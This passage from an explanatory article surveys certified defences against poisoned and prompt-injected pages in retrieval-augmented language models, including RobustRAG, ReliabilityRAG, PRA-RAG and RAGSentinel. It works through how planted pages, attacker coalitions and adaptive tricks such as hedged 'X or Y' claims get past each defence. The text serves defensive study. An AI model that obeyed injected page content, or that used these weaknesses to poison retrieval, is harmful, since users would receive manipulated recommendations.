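| E's camera | 1 | No | No |
| The fake shop | 1 | No | No |

At the usual threshold, the model receives the names A, B and D in alphabetical order, with no sign that D had twice as much support. The method is therefore more a filter than a vote, and any coalition that reaches the threshold gets through. A threshold of three would remove both makers, because they are rivals with two pages each, but it would not remove five pages that worked together. Higher thresholds also delete more keywords from honest pages.

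The defence is also weaker when few pages give usable answers. If only five pages address the question, the threshold falls to one and every planted keyword passes. This may partly explain why one planted page still produced the attacker's answer to 9% to 15% of short questions.

### Combining answers word by word

Keywords are a poor basis for a long answer, so RobustRAG has a second version that combines information from the pages while the model is writing. At each step, the model uses each page separately to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program then adds up each token's probabilities across the pages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a set margin, the program adds that token to the answer. Otherwise, the model picks a token without using any page.

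No page can add more than 1 to a token's total, whatever it contains. If nine honest pages give "Everest" a total of 6.2 and "K2" a total of 1.1, one planted page can narrow the gap from 5.1 to no less than 4.1. With a required margin of 4, the model still picks "Everest". At that margin, if the honest pages' gap is between 3 and 5, the attacker may be able to switch the choice to the token the model would have picked without any pages. If the gap is 3 or less, the model always picks that token. The attacker can insert a token of its own only if the required margin is smaller than the number of planted pages. For short answers, the researchers set the margin at zero, so one planted page may be able to insert a token when the gap is 1 or less.

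### What the certificate guarantees

Here, a certificate is a proof that an answer stays correct no matter what a limited number of planted pages contain. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and every detail of the defence.

Suppose a system reads three pages about the highest mountain, one of which may be planted, and the keyword threshold is two. The honest answers are "Everest, Nepal" and "Everest, Himalayas". Both include "Everest", so it is certain to stay on the list. The attacker can raise "Nepal" or "Himalayas" from one to two by repeating them, but a new word such as "Fuji" can't get past one. Only four lists are possible: "Everest" alone, with either of the other words, or with both. The researchers run the model on all four, and if every answer is correct, they count the question as certified. If the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, there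 are too many lists to check and the question counts as a failure.

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with ten pages, one of which could be planted. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the biographies, which another model scored out of 100.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | Keywords, no attack | Keywords, guaranteed | Word by word, no attack | Word by word, guaranteed |
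|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news questions | 61 | 64 | 34 | 61 | 31 |
| Google search questions | 57 | 56 | 31 | 53 | 36 |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 70.6 | 38.8 |

Without an attack, accuracy barely fell on short questions, but the keyword version lost nearly ten points on biographies. The guaranteed figures are much lower because they allow for the worst possible page. In an actual prompt injection attack on the news questions, ordinary RAG was right 1% of the time and the keyword version 64%. The defence needs ten separate readings, but it took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG because each reading is short and they can run in parallel.

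The guarantee covers a set of test questions, not the answer a user receives. To calculate the guarantee, researchers need the correct answer and a set of pages they know to be honest, and a camera buyer has neither. An agent that only counts votes can make a weaker check as it works. If the winning answer leads by more votes than the largest coalition could control, it also has the most support among the honest pages.

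An operator can also have the model read pages in small groups. With the word-by-word version, Mistral 7B lost no accuracy on news questions when it read pages in groups of three, compared with seven points when it read pages one at a time. But ten pages make only four groups, so two planted pages in different groups can corrupt half of the groups' answers.

### The largest set of pages that agree

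ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues designed for web search, also begins by getting a separate answer from each page and discarding pages that yield "I don't know". A second model, trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another, then compares every pair of answers. From these comparisons, the program builds a graph in which each page is a point and a line joins any two pages whose answers conflict. It looks for the largest set of pages with no lines between them, and the language model writes its final answer from the original text of those pages.

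In an example with five documents, two of them corrupted, documents 1, 2 and 3 form one such set and documents 1, 2 and 5 form another. The program picks the first because document 3 ranks above document 5 in the search results. If the third document had been planted and the fifth honest, the same rule would have picked the set with the planted one. The rule compares the highest-ranked members first, so a set that contains the top search result wins any tie with a set that lacks it.

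The program selects exactly the honest pages if they are in the majority, they all agree, and the contradiction detector never makes a mistake. With an imperfect detector, the proof covers cases where at most a fifth of the pages are corrupted. The chance of selecting a corrupted page then shrinks rapidly as the number of pages grows.

This second guarantee requires the detector to improve as the list gets longer. With ten pages, two of them corrupted, it must wrongly report a contradiction between honest pages less than 6.25% of the time. With 100 pages, the limit is 0.625%. The proof also requires a large enough list, so Shen and colleagues simulated short lists, using a detector that wrongly reported contradictions between honest pages 5% of the time and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. The program almost never selected a corrupted page until there were more than about three among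 ten, or seven among 20.

The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with ten pages and one injected page, placed either first or last in the list.

| Method | News questions: no attack | Top page | Last page | Biographies: no attack | Top page | Last page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

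ReliabilityRAG did much better on biographies because the model wrote from whole pages instead of a list of keywords. It took 0.61 seconds per question with Mistral 7B, compared with 0.17 for ordinary RAG. Finding the largest set took less than a thousandth of a second.

One robustness check raises doubts about how much the detector contributes. The researchers randomly reversed up to half of its verdicts, and at half it is no better than chance. At that rate, with an injected page in last place, Mistral 7B still answered 51% of the news questions correctly, compared with 60% with the working detector and 12% with no defence. Much of the protection in that test therefore came from something else, probably from discarding several pages and preferring highly ranked ones.

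Checking every set is practical for about 20 pages. For longer lists, the program repeatedly draws random pairs of pages, favouring high-ranked ones, gets an answer from each pair and looks for contradictions among the answers. In the tests with 50 pages, each page was 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. By my calculation from these weights, the top four pages account for 35% of draws and the bottom 25 for 6.7%. An attacker who controlled the top four would contaminate more than half of the pairs, compared with about 13% for one who controlled the bottom 25. In the experiments, a single injected page produced the attacker's answer about 22% of the time from the top position and 1% from the bottom.

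### What rival attackers do to the graph

The proofs assume the worst case, in which planted pages never contradict one another. Pages planted by rival attackers do contradict one another, which splits the attackers' side of the graph into smaller sets. The experiments used only one planted answer per question, so they did not test the consequences derived here.

In the earlier vote, four honest pages recommend D's camera and three rivals have two pages each. With a perfect detector, the largest set without contradictions is the four honest pages. The model therefore reads only honest pages, even though six of the ten are planted, which is beyond the limit of both theorems. As in a vote, the honest set only has to be larger than the largest coalition.

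The graph has no such effect on an attacker who contradicts nobody. In the original camera search, the fake shop claims to sell every camera at a discount, which is compatible with any recommendation, so the largest set contains the shop's page and the four pages that favour D's camera. The model reads all five together and may advise the user to buy D's camera from the fake shop.

Rivals can also end up in the same set. For example, A's and B's four pages might all claim that maker C's cameras are unreliable, and outnumber the two honest pages that mention C.

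Honest pages also don't help if they are irrelevant. Shen and colleagues found that only 26% of the pages retrieved for the news questions contained the correct answer word for word. Other pages may have given it in different words, but at that rate a list of ten would have two or three useful pages, which a coalition of three could match or outnumber.

### Comparing pages as vectors

Two defences from 2026 compare pages as vectors before the language model answers, so the model doesn't have to generate a separate answer from each page. Neither defence can benefit much from rivalry between adversaries.

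*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with eight pages and forms all 56 groups of three. It turns each group into a vector and finds the group whose vector is closest to more than half of all the groups. It then gives the model a weighted average of that group's three pages.

The guarantee holds only if more than half of the groups are clean, meaning they contain no planted page. With one planted page among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are, so the guarantee covers only one planted page. Rivalry between the adversaries doesn't change this count, because a group containing one of A's pages is not clean whether or not B opposes A. With four honest pages among ten, only four of the 120 groups are clean.

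The certificate also differs from RobustRAG's in that it limits how far planted pages can turn the combined vector and does not directly show whether the answer is correct. For Mistral 7B on Google search questions, the limit under one attack averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. For Vicuna 7B, the limits under attack were all above 90 degrees, the angle at which cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two vectors are, falls to zero. To conclude that the program will choose honest pages, Tan and colleagues must also assume that groups with planted pages lie well away from clean ones.

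The measured results were better than the guarantee suggests. The table compares the two defences for Mistral 7B with one planted page among eight.

| Method | Search questions: correct | Attacker's answer | Multi-step questions: correct | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 26% | 46% | 17% | 48% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 66% | 9% | 56% | 24% |
| PRA-RAG | 62% | 1% | 37% | 3% |

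PRA-RAG almost eliminated the planted answers but gave fewer correct answers than RobustRAG, especially on questions that take several steps. It would look like the better defence if judged by attack success rate alone. It was faster in these tests, taking about 6 seconds per question compared with 26 or 27 for RobustRAG.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how adding each page to the question shifts the internal state of a separate model. It subtracts what the shifts have in common, finds a central point that a minority of extreme values can't move far, and keeps the half of the pages closest to it. With one planted page among ten, the attacker's answer appeared in at most 11% of replies across three attacks, three sets of questions and three small models. The drop in accuracy varied widely, and Llama 3.1 8B lost between 7 and 15 percentage points when there was no attack.

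The proof requires honest pages to be in the majority and clearly separate from planted ones. A majority alone isn't enough. When four of ten pages were planted, the attacker's answer was already becoming more common than the correct one. The proof's allowance for differences between honest pages is four times as large with four planted pages as with one, so honest pages have to agree much more closely.

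Because this method always keeps half of the pages, it can't benefit from rivalry between adversaries when honest pages are a minority. If four of ten pages are honest, the model receives five, and at least one of them is planted. The researchers combined two kinds of attack, with one page each, and the success rate stayed below 12%. But they measured success against a single target answer, so the two pages probably represented a coalition rather than rivals.

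### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers adapt to it. Xu and colleagues surveyed 135 studies published up to April 2026 and found that few defences had been tested against attackers who knew how those defences worked. RobustRAG is one exception, because its certificate covers such attackers by design. This is the main reason to accept its lower guaranteed scores.

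Shen and colleagues tested an attacker who exploits the contradiction detector. If the honest answer is X, a planted page that supports Y conflicts with it, but one that supports the weaker claim "X or Y" usually doesn't. In the version for 50 pages, with a planted page at the top of the list, this change led the defence to select that page for 72% of questions, up from 61%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model tended to choose X when the other pages supported only X.

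A more serious possibility is a page that seems harmless when read alone but changes the answer when read with others. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but didn't test it. ReliabilityRAG selects pages by their separate answers but then lets the model read the selected pages together, so separate reading no longer protects the final answer. In RobustRAG, the model never reads the pages together.

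Quan and colleagues designed three attacks that target different steps of their own method. These raised the attack success rate on one set of questions from 8% to 11%. The attackers knew the procedure but couldn't run the model that compares the pages. That model could be free to download, as it was in the main experiments, and a determined attacker could guess which one it is. The researchers list attackers' direct access to the model as an unsolved problem. PRA-RAG has been tested against only four existing attacks, none designed to defeat it.

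### Pages that can lie but not give commands

Reading pages separately also limits prompt injection, provided the model has no tools while it reads. If it could send email at that stage, one successful injected command would make it send a harmful email before any vote took place.

A safer agent uses only the user's request to plan its steps, which are to read ten pages, extract one recommendation from each, count them and report the winner. Nothing on a page can add a step. If A's page contains a command to buy A's camera, the command can produce at most one recommendation for A, the same as an ordinary dishonest review could.

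This separation of instructions from data doesn't check whether the data are true, so A's invented laboratory result still gets through. Xu and colleagues similarly note that defences against injected instructions don't by themselves prevent poisoning. The agent needs the separation to stop pages from controlling it, and also needs a vote or similar rule to limit the effect of false claims.

### Questions that separate answers can't settle

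Some questions can't be answered from any single page. Suppose the user wants the camera with the longest battery life among those that fit a lens they already own. One page lists battery tests and another lists compatible lenses. A model that reads only one of these pages should reply "I don't know".

Quan and colleagues retested RobustRAG on three small models and found this effect. Without any attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points on ordinary search questions, but by 16 to 21 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Attacks with one planted page also succeeded more often on HotpotQA (23% to 34% of cases) than on the ordinary questions (6% to 18%).

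Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and applying the defence to each. That should help, but each simpler question then needs enough uncorrupted pages of its own. If the defence answers each of three questions correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right only 73% of the time.

Matters of opinion cause a different problem, because honest disagreement looks like contradiction. In the camera search, the graph removes the honest reviewer who preferred E's camera along with makers A's and B's pages, so the user never learns that experts differed. Shen and colleagues propose that a system could detect several large sets and present each as a separate view. But if two honest reviewers favour E's camera and two of maker A's pages favour A's camera, the two views look equally well supported.

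None of these methods can recover an answer that attackers have crowded out. RobustRAG's guarantee falls to zero when five of ten pages are planted, and in the poisoning contests described earlier, a single attacker could fill all five slots. In that case, the only thing that helps is better control over which pages reach the model. Developers have worked on this much less. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 attacks begin with material planted before retrieval, but only four defences act at that point.

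The same rules also suppress an honest page that is right when the others are wrong. Suppose nine reviews praise D's camera, and the tenth page is a safety notice, published this morning, that its battery can catch fire. The notice's keywords appear in only one answer, so RobustRAG may discard them. In the graph, the notice contradicts nine pages that agree with each other. A guarantee that no single page can change the answer applies to the notice too. To use the notice, the agent would have to treat it differently from a review, for instance by checking it with the manufacturer or the safety regulator before recommending the camera.
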